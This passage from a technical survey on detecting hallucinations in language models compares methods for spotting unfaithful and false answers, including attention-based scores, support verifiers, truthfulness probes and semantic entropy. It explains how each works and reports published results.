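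The nearest match is probably an answer about something that does not exist. Bang and colleagues test for this with NonExistentRefusal, a set of questions about invented things such as animals, products and businesses. One of these is Storyhouse, and any detail a model gives about it is made up. This differs from an addition to a record in two ways. The Mill does have a terrace, so an addition to its record can be true, whereas a description of Storyhouse's shelves cannot be. Also, a detector can find the added terrace by reading the record, but it has to know something about bookstores in Hong Kong to find the error about Storyhouse.

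Omitting part of a source can have an equivalent in answers about the world, but only if someone specifies what a complete answer contains. A short question often does this. For example, an answer to "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" is incomplete if it doesn't name the person. PreciseWikiQA counts some of these incomplete answers as false refusals.

The prompt "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion" is harder. It comes from LongWiki, another of Bang and colleagues' tests, which scores answers of a paragraph or more. To stop models from getting a good score with one safe sentence, it includes Recall@32, the number of supported claims in the answer as a share of 32. This measure penalises short answers, but it has no list of what the answer should cover. An answer with 32 supported claims about rainfall would get full marks even if it never mentioned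 whether anyone was hurt.

So the second assumption holds for additions, and for omissions whenever the question is open. The first assumption is weaker, because a support verifier does not need the type of slot error specified in advance. For example, Dušek and Kasner's entailment check detects all three types with one trained model, as long as it is given a list of facts.

Nobody has written that list for an open-ended closed-book question, and a separate closed-book detector would face the same gap. The argument shows that completeness needs its own check and specification, but it does not show whether that check needs a different trained model.

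### How a model uses its context

The third argument is about what happens inside the generating model. Its premises are that unfaithful answers often come from a failure to use the source, which cannot happen when there is no source, and that a good detector looks for signs of that failure. Three methods built for context-grounded settings show what those signs might be.

They all depend on how a *transformer*, the usual kind of language model, processes text. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state and passes it through a stack of layers. Most layers add to the hidden state in two stages. First, a set of *attention heads* brings in information from earlier tokens, each head weighting some tokens more than others. Then a *feed-forward network* processes each token's state on its own. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of what the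 model learned in training.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses this division of labour to distinguish what a model takes from its context and what it takes from memory. The paper assumes that the retrieved passages are accurate and relevant, so it treats a response that departs from them as an error.

1. **Find the copying heads.** A head copies if attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that same token. The researchers estimate how strongly each head does this from the model's weights.
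2. **Calculate an external context score.** When the model generates a token, the method takes the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most. It averages their final hidden states and measures the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the generated token. A high score means that the new token is close in meaning to the text the head attended to.
3. **Calculate a parametric knowledge score.** "Parametric" knowledge is what the model stores in its weights. A technique called the *logit lens* converts a hidden state partway through the model into probabilities for the next token. The method does this just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. A large difference suggests that the network added a lot from memory.
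4. **Combine the two scores.** For each token *t*, the hallucination score is

*H(t)* = α × Σ*P(t)* − β × Σ*E(t)*

Here *P* is the parametric knowledge score, summed over selected feed-forward networks, and *E* is the external context score, summed over selected copying heads. The weights α and β are positive. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

A token therefore looks suspicious if the model relied heavily on memory to produce it and the token has little to do with the context the model attended to. If The Mill's record shows that it doesn't take reservations but the model writes that it does, perhaps because most restaurants in the training data did, the score should rise.

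Sun and colleagues call the two scores proxies, but they tested whether the scores reflect real differences in the model's behavior. On Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for faithful responses than for unfaithful ones. The researchers also replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, made five of the feed-forward networks contribute ten times as much. Each change affected the model's predictions on faithful responses more than the same change to comparable heads or networks did.

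A model can attend to the right passage and still be unfaithful to it. In 77.5% of the unfaithful cases examined, with GPT-4o as the judge, the attention heads had found the right passage, but the model lost the information somewhere between attending to it and producing the next word.

The context score also accounts for much of the above method's performance on RAGTruth. The table gives the method's AUROCs with each score alone and with both.

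| Generating model | Parametric knowledge only | External context only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

On RAGTruth, adding the memory score improves on the context score by only 0.01 or 0.02. On a second dataset, Dolly, the two scores did about equally well alone, and combining them helped a little more than on RAGTruth. The method also needs tuning. For the RAGTruth results, the researchers used one copying head and ten feed-forward networks for Llama 2 7B, but three heads and 30 networks for Llama 3 8B.

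Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use attention alone. Each time the model generates a token, they calculate the average attention that a head gives to the tokens of the context, *A*(context), and to the tokens the model has already written, *A*(new). The *lookback ratio* is

*A*(context) / (*A*(context) + *A*(new))

If an attention head gives the context tokens an average weight of 0.003 and the new tokens 0.001, its ratio is 0.75. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. The method averages these over a stretch of text, and a linear classifier trained on labelled examples weights each head. When Chuang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same task, with the boundaries of the faulty passages given, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on question answering and 0.89 on summarization.

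More attention to the context is a good sign in some heads and a bad sign in others, and the classifier works best when it can use both kinds. The researchers suggest that the second kind keeps the answer consistent with what the model has already written.

*LUMINA* again measures the use of context and the use of memory separately, but without choosing particular heads or layers. To measure the use of context, it runs the model on the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the probabilities for each next token. If swapping the documents barely changes the probabilities, the model was probably not using them. To measure the use of memory, it applies the logit lens at every layer and checks how late the model settles on its final token. Settling later counts as heavier use of memory. The final score is the memory measure minus the context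 measure, with equal weights by default.

Without a context, none of the three methods works as designed. *ReDeEP* has no context tokens from which to take the top 10%, the lookback ratio has no context tokens to average over, and *LUMINA* has no documents to swap for random ones. This is the strongest evidence for the third argument, because a closed-book setting removes part of what these detectors measure rather than only making them perform badly.

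But the claim applies only to the context half of the scores. The memory half of *ReDeEP* does not use the context tokens directly, and *LUMINA* calculates its memory measure without documents to confirm that it rises when the model has none. The memory score is hard to interpret in a closed-book task, though. Heavy use of memory is a warning sign in a context-grounded task, but a model without a context needs its memory even to answer "Paris" correctly. A high score there does not distinguish a remembered fact from an invented one.

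The lookback ratio has a similar problem. Bar-Shalom and colleagues calculate a version of it over the whole prompt, including the question and the instructions. This version can be calculated in both settings, but in a closed-book task it measures attention to the question, which may be useful to know but provides little information about evidence.

### Whether one trained model could still serve both

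These arguments show that the two tasks have different definitions and that some hand-designed scores fit only one of them. Neither point proves that a single trained model cannot do both tasks. A classifier learns whatever patterns help it predict its labels, and the patterns in unfaithful text may overlap with those in false text, even if the errors have different causes.

Some detectors that don't distinguish unfaithfulness from falsehood already do well on context-grounded answers. *LUMINA* compares its method with SAPLMA, a probe from closed-book research that reads the hidden state of an answer's last token. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA trained for RAG answers had a higher AUROC than *LUMINA* for Mistral 7B (0.81 against 0.77), a slightly lower one for Llama 2 13B (0.83 against 0.86), and a much lower one for Llama 2 7B (0.65 against 0.76).

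A plain uncertainty estimator, which needs no training, nearly matched *LUMINA* for Llama 2 7B on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Its AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.915 for *LUMINA*. This is weak evidence because the published precision and recall figures imply a test of only about 80 answers, and *LUMINA* had a clear lead for the other two models.

SAPLMA's results show that one design can suit both settings after retraining. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the same trained monitor, LEMON, in both. LEMON represents an answer as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are the links between them. It merges the whole prompt into one point, so the network has the same form whether the prompt contains a long document or just a question. It also uses the probability that the generating model gave to each token. The researchers trained LEMON only on RAGTruth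 tasks, where every answer has a source, and then tested it on Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, two datasets in which models answer from memory.

The better of LEMON's two versions had an average AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth answers from models it had not seen in training. On the closed-book answers, also from unseen models, the average was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities alone. LEMON was trained only on unfaithful text, yet it was about as good at finding errors in text without a source as in text with one.

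LEMON is a direct counterexample to the claim that a detector for one setting cannot work in the other. However, it is fairly weak in both. For individual closed-book models, its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, on tests of 100 answers or fewer. The researchers compared it with token probabilities, not with a version of LEMON trained on closed-book answers, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy is lost by using one detector for both settings.

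## The case for one detector

LEMON shows that one detector can find errors in both settings, though not very reliably. There are two separate reasons to think a single detector could do better. First, once a search has fetched documents about a claim that a model made without a source, checking the claim against them is the same task as checking a summary against an article. Second, if something in a model's activations changes when it makes things up, the same change should appear whether or not it had a source.

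The arguments lead to different predictions. If the argument about text is right, a support verifier should work in either setting as long as it gets the right documents, and many of its failures should come from the search. If the argument about the model is right, a detector could work without documents, but it would miss any error that leaves no trace in the activations.

### Turning a closed-book claim into a context-grounded one

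*MiniCheck* (2024) makes the argument about text explicitly. Earlier work had mostly treated errors in closed-book answers and errors in summaries as separate problems, but the paper points out that both require the same basic operation, which is to check a statement against documents. A verifier *M* takes a document *D* and a claim *c*, and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. With several documents, the claim passes if any one of them supports it:

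verdict(*c*) = max<sub>*j*</sub> *M*(*D<sub>j</sub>*, *c*)

*M* is the same for a summary, where the only document is the article, and for a closed-book answer, where the documents are whatever the search returns.

A long answer contains many claims, so most systems split it into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did this for biographies. They asked language models about 183 people and split each answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. They scored atomic facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. When human annotators checked the facts, the average score was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT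 and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

Min and colleagues define the score as support from a chosen knowledge source, not as truth. Strictly speaking, it tests faithfulness to a source that the evaluator picks after the model has answered.

The Mill example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose someone asks a model about the restaurant without giving it the record, and the model answers, "The Mill is an Italian restaurant by the river. It has a terrace, but it does not take reservations." The answer splits into four claims, with "it" replaced by the restaurant's name so that each claim makes sense alone. The table gives the correct verdicts for three sets of evidence that a search might return.

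| Claim | Old record | Old record and a review that mentions the terrace | Restaurant's current website |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Mill serves Italian food | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The Mill is by the river | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The Mill has a terrace | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| The Mill does not take reservations | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
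| Share supported | 75% | 100% | 75% |

The verifier makes no mistake in any column. With only the old record, it tests faithfulness to that record and flags the claim about the terrace. With the current website, it flags the false claim about reservations. With the old record and the review, it approves everything, including the false claim. One verifier can therefore check both faithfulness and truth, but the evidence determines which one it checks, and a score of 75% can come from either check.

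### From FActScore to research agents

Min and colleagues also automated the judging step, and found that documents made ChatGPT's estimate much more accurate. Without any evidence, ChatGPT gave InstructGPT's facts a score of 82%, far above the human figure of 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, it gave them 47.6%. A small Llama model without evidence came within about seven points of the human figure, which is barely better than random guessing, which gives 50% and is off by 7.5 points.

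SAFE, a 2024 system from Wei and colleagues, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It sends a series of queries and judges each fact from the short snippets in the search results. This covers far more topics, but it takes many steps. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, counted an average of 94 searches and 125 language model calls for each answer of about 465 words. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, note that such pipelines can take more than 100 seconds per answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split an answer into claims and verify them in a single pass.

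*MiniCheck* instead used a small model to make the verifier cheaper to run. A small model needs training examples in which support for a claim depends on several sentences at once, so the researchers used GPT-4 to create them in two ways.

One method starts with a claim and breaks it into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that The Mill has a terrace, the pair might be "Every restaurant on Weir Lane has a terrace" and "The Mill is on Weir Lane." GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences, and another that leaves one of them out and so probably no longer supports the claim. The other method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary lose their support.

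The researchers combined the 14,000 examples these methods produced with 21,000 from an existing inference dataset. The best version, with 770 million parameters, came within a point of GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark that mixes context-grounded and closed-book answers, at less than 1/400 of the cost. The model can serve both settings because all its training labels record whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

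More recent systems focus on the search. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for research reports written by AI agents. The verifier reads the whole report to establish what a claim means, plans varied searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then looks for particular details in each document, and either searches again or gives a verdict. Using GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the claims in their test correctly and cost about $1.16 per claim. SAFE, with the same model, judged 55.9% correctly.

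That comparison probably makes the new system look somewhat better than it is. PhD-level specialists working alone matched only 60.8% of a hidden set of known answers, so Huang and colleagues had them revise their labels after reading AI verifiers' verdicts and reasons, including this system's. But the system also agreed with the labels of two older datasets 82% and 85% of the time, so its accuracy does not depend entirely on labels it influenced.

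### Where errors enter

Splitting an answer into claims rarely garbles it. In a hand check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues see a bigger problem in splits that are too fine or change the original meaning. Their system maps which people, places and things a sentence connects and checks the sentence whole unless those connections are complicated.

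It is less clear that splitting makes the verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered the best small model's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. The paper suggests that splitting may still help the search.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found a similar pattern in 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. Splitting a rumour into parts helped significantly only when each part came with its own evidence, selected by human annotators. Repeating all the evidence for every part did not help and often made the verdicts worse. A wrong verdict on one part harmed the final verdict more than a verdict of "unverified" did.

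The search can miss evidence. One of Min and colleagues' annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported, although Wikipedia mentions this in its article on the newspaper, but not in the one on Arbore. Automatic checkers make the same mistake on a larger scale. In Huang and colleagues' test, SAFE approved only 41% of the claims it should have approved, and they observe that checkers of this type often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. An "unsupported" verdict can therefore mean either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that the search found nothing useful.

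Fetching more text does not necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 10 search snippets per sentence, it caught 16% of the sentences it should have rejected. It caught 11% with 20 snippets and 9% with passages from full web pages, perhaps because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. A second search aimed at the doubtful parts of a sentence raised the share to 52% with 10 snippets.

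The search can also return something false. Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala said that the film *Kick* had brought him "various" awards for a debut director, while a table in Wikipedia correctly listed one. A verifier that read only the sentence would have approved the error. *MiniCheck*'s rule for combining documents increases this risk, because one mistaken page is enough to approve a claim even if every other page contradicts it. *FactReasoner* (2025) tries to avoid this kind of problem by reasoning about how all the claims and retrieved texts relate to one another, instead of judging the claims one by one.

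*MiroEval* (2026), a test of research agents, pools the user's attachments with web results and notes that the two may disagree. Pooling makes sense if the aim is to find out what is true, but a checker that accepts support from anywhere in the pool will miss unfaithfulness when the web supports a claim and the attachment doesn't. Using one verifier for both standards therefore means running it twice, on separate sets of evidence.

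These problems don't require a different verifier in each setting. They do limit how far the argument about text applies to closed-book answers, because gaps and errors in the documents would affect the verdicts of even a perfect judge of support. Huang and colleagues make the same point about checking a report against its own citations, where support from a text is not the same as support from scientific consensus.

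### Looking for a signal inside the model

The argument about the model avoids the search. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs to represent whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

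One reason they give for why such a model would write a false sentence is that it commits to one token at a time. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening but has few true endings, and GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe, SAPLMA, which *LUMINA* later retrained for RAG, on a set of 6,084 true and false sentences that they built on six topics. Most of the sentences came from tables of facts. A true sentence stated a value from the table, and a false one used the value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". This is the same kind of error as a wrong value in data-to-text generation, except that the model never sees the table.

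The probe is a small neural network that outputs the probability that a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell tested it on a topic they had left out of training, so it could not succeed just by learning which chemical elements or cities went with which label. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few examples, gave about 54%.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results but thought the test was too easy. Some of the false sentences, such as one about a zebra that flies, were so absurd that a model would be unlikely to write them. With more realistic data, they found that generalizing to sentences that models had written was still difficult. Researchers still use the method; *LUMOS* (2026), for example, uses it to pick answers to multiple-choice questions.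 But Azaria and Mitchell expressly excluded errors relative to a given input, so their results show at most a signal of falsehood, not one that also covers unfaithfulness.

*Semantic entropy* needs no labelled examples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have the model answer the same question ten times and then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which is the same two-way test that Dušek and Kasner used to compare a text with its record. The score is the entropy over the groups:

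*SE* = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*)

*P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in the group can serve as an estimate. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, even if their wording varies. The three birthdays that a model gave for Adam Kalai each form their own group, so they score log 3, or about 1.1, the maximum for three answers.

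Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. But the method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

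The calculation would work the same way with a document in the prompt. But Farquhar and colleagues removed the passages from the datasets that included them, because models that could read the passages made too few mistakes to study. Their results are therefore evidence only about closed-book answers.

### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that can score each token as the model writes it. They had models write long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, marked the names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported or not. Entities for which it found too little information counted as hallucinated.

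The simpler version of the probe is linear. For each token, it takes the hidden state *h* from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest *p* of any of its tokens, because often only one token is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, it may be just the final digits. A second version also trains *LoRA adapters*, small additions to the model's own layers. These improve detection but can change what the model writes, so training includes a penalty to limit the change.

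The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The most interesting result for the argument about the model is that the probes separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on MATH. They were trained on labels for entities in factual text, and a mathematical solution usually has no entities to invent. The probes may therefore have learned a broader signal of error than the labels described.

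The probes are not yet accurate enough to rely on. On LongFact, the better probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of the supported ones. When Obeso and colleagues made the model decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high, it lost about half of its correct answers in exchange for a meaningful reduction in hallucinations. Errors in the labels are part of the problem. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probe doesn't need search when it runs, but it was trained on search results, so it may have learned some of the search's mistakes.

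Obeso and colleagues then ran each probe on text from other models. Across five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. They conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that different models share.

This helps anyone who wants to monitor several models with one probe, but it complicates the argument about the model. When Llama processes a text that Mistral wrote, Llama's activations can only reflect the text and how it compares with what Llama learned in training, not whether Mistral was making something up. Probes on larger models also did better on every model's text, as we would expect if they used the reading model's knowledge, but the larger models also had larger adapters.

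So the signal may be closer to a closed-book fact check by whichever model reads the text. That would help more with false claims than with unfaithful ones. If a model had learned in training that The Mill has a terrace, this kind of probe would probably not flag the terrace in a description based on the record, even if the record did not support it. The probes might also respond to a mismatch with a document in the prompt, but Obeso and colleagues did not train them for that, and they list contradictions of a supplied source among the errors they do not target.

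### Errors without any sign of doubt

Agreement among a model's answers is not evidence that they are true. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model might name the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training.

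A source can make wrong answers more consistent. If a model copies from The Mill's old record, all ten answers will contain the same false claim, that the restaurant does not take reservations, and the semantic entropy will be 0. That low score is correct as a test of faithfulness, since the record supports the claim.

A confident misreading is a more serious failure for semantic entropy, which misses it by either standard. Llama 2 7B wrote that The Lark was open from 17:00 to 22:00 every day, although the record listed it as closed on Mondays. If the model repeated those hours ten times, the semantic entropy would again be 0, but the answer would be unfaithful and, assuming the record was right, also false. A probe has a better chance of catching this because it can learn from labelled examples of consistent errors, but only if the activations for a misreading differ from those for a correct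 reading. A support verifier can compare the answer with the record and reject it because of the Monday closure, even if the model shows no doubt.

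## The case for dividing errors by how the model produced them

The arguments so far classify errors by what they conflict with, either the source or the world. A third view is that, for any detector that relies on the model's internal states or its uncertainty, errors should instead be divided by the process that produced them, because that process determines how easy they are to detect. Two false answers can come from quite different processes, and a false answer can come from the same process as a true one.

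### Recall-based and detached errors

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with two false answers. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" probably has no information about her and picks a plausible city. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using something it learned, because his name and the city often appear together, although he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true answer from the same association is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there.)

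The paper calls the Chicago answer an *associated hallucination* and the Portland answer an *unassociated* one. *Recall-based* and *detached* describe the difference more directly.

1. They wrote 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them.
2. They marked each answer right or wrong using the facts in Wikidata, an online knowledge base.
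3. They ran the model again while blocking its attention to the person's name, and measured how much the output probabilities changed.
4. They took the average change for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer with a larger change was recall-based, and any other wrong answer was detached.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Because it is an average, some correct answers also fall below it, so a small change doesn't prove that the model recalled nothing.

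Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 recall-based errors and 7,381 detached ones. The table gives AUROCs for how well several detectors told each kind of error from correct answers.

| Detector | Llama, recall-based | Llama, detached | Mistral, recall-based | Mistral, detached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
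| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes were trained and tested on the same kind of error, so a failure to transfer doesn't explain the low scores. Checking whether repeated answers agree gave a similar result, with AUROCs of about 0.62 for recall-based errors and 0.84 for detached ones. In the later layers, the hidden states of recall-based errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while detached errors formed a separate cluster.

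Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. The states do carry some information about truth, since the best probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance. The evidence is limited to short completions about four kinds of personal fact.

A probe can have a good average score despite this weakness. If one probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on recall-based errors and 0.93 on detached ones, its overall score on Llama's natural mix would be 0.89, because only 16% of the errors were recall-based. That share depends on the questions asked. For questions about the least popular people, as measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of all answers were recall-based errors and 94% were detached errors. For the most popular people, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were recall-based and therefore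 hard to detect.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) support this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They trained small models on invented people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace, and varied how often the prediction held. As the association grew stronger, every detector they tested, including a linear probe, got worse at finding false answers. They also found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave more confident and more consistent answers when the things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

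### Errors despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separates these errors from errors of ignorance. It asked each of three models every question six times, and counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and unknown if all six were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 66% of the answers counted as known and 31% as unknown. The few questions with mixed results were set aside.

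They then asked the known questions again with different instructions. Some prompts called for accuracy, some imitated a particular kind of user, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. Another was a story, with typing errors, about a student named Bob who only needs to pass a test. The models now answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to give responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

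To check that the two groups differed, the researchers used *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They added a vector that pointed from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. This gives the model no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors of ignorance. The difference supports the division, but steering still failed on about four in five of the errors despite knowledge, so the result is stronger evidence about the groups on average than about any single answer.

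The probe results are more encouraging. A probe trained under one prompt setting to tell errors despite knowledge from correct answers lost less than five percentage points when Simhi and colleagues tested it under another, even though any two settings had only 29% to 47% of their combined errors in common. This is good evidence that a probe can handle new wording. But the model and the type of question stayed the same, and no prompt supplied a source, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on summaries.

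*HACK* also divides errors by the model's certainty. Between 9% and 43% of the errors despite knowledge were made with high certainty. Methods that have a model decline to answer when its certainty is low did much worse on these errors than on errors in general, while the performance of probes dropped much less.

The two papers' divisions do not match. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether a model that places Obama's birth in Chicago could name Honolulu on another attempt, and Simhi and colleagues did not test whether the answer "Arctic fox" came from an association with Greenland. A recall-based error could be an error of ignorance or an error despite knowledge. Dividing errors by how the model produced them therefore does not yet give a single classification that could replace the division between source and world.

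### Whether the same neurons predict errors in every domain

If errors on different subjects come from the same internal process, signs of that process should appear whatever the subject. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such signs in individual neurons, the units of a model's feed-forward networks. The researchers used TriviaQA answers to train a classifier that could use only a few neurons, and it selected fewer than one in a thousand. In five of six models, those neurons also helped to predict errors on other general questions, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right only 43% of the time on questions about nonexistent things, worse than one that used random neurons.

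In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested a wider range of subjects. They asked five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions in each of six domains. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the size of its output weights, trained a sparse classifier on the scores from each domain, and tested every classifier on all six domains. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models.

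| Training domain | Task | Same domain | Average of the other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Law | Identify a court's holding | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of financial text | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice school questions | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Morality | Make commonsense moral judgements | 0.85 | 0.57 |
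| Code | Detect security vulnerabilities | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. The main exception was transfer between law and science, where the AUROC was about 0.7 in both directions. Some classifiers did much worse than chance. In one model, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually rated correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

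Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations. Models may store knowledge about each domain in different neurons, so retrieval failures show up in different places. They may use different reasoning circuits for each domain. Or their confidence may be miscalibrated differently in each domain, in which case the classifiers learned the miscalibration instead of a mechanism behind the errors. Vaddi and Vaddi lean towards the first two explanations but say their data cannot show which is correct.

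The format of the tasks is another possible explanation. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another. A classifier that learned to associate signs of a "yes" answer with errors in the first task would do worse than chance in the second, even if the subject made no difference.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, varied the format less by using three sets of open-ended questions. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers transferred between the sets above chance in all six directions, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. This was an easier test, because they kept only questions that the model got right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. Even so, the result suggests that some of the failure in the six-domain study came from the change of task.

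The three datasets may share a signal even though no neuron was selected for all of them. Of the 22 neurons selected, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so the classifier could have used others that carried much the same information. Transfer scores are better evidence of whether the datasets share a signal than lists of selected neurons.

### When the answer is in the source

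All these studies are mostly or entirely closed-book. Their categories depend on what a model learned in training, but a model given a source can also read the answer there, fail to read it, or read it and not use it.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how strong recall can cause an unfaithful answer. The question is how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has, and the accompanying passage has been altered to give the number as 2 instead of the correct 46. The researchers kept such questions only if the model gave the remembered answer in at least four of five attempts without the passage. They then added the passage and checked which answer the model preferred.

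| Answer | Faithful to the passage | True | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46 | No | Yes | Memory |
| 2 | Yes | No | The passage |

If the model answers 46 every time, the semantic entropy is 0. A probe that responds to recall will probably treat 46 like any other well-remembered fact, which is right if the aim is to detect false answers and wrong if the aim is to detect unfaithful ones. *ReDeEP*'s memory score, by contrast, would count the same strong recall as a warning. (The passage still says that 23 chromosomes come from each parent, so a careful reader could work out 46 from it. A cleaner test would have changed those numbers too.)

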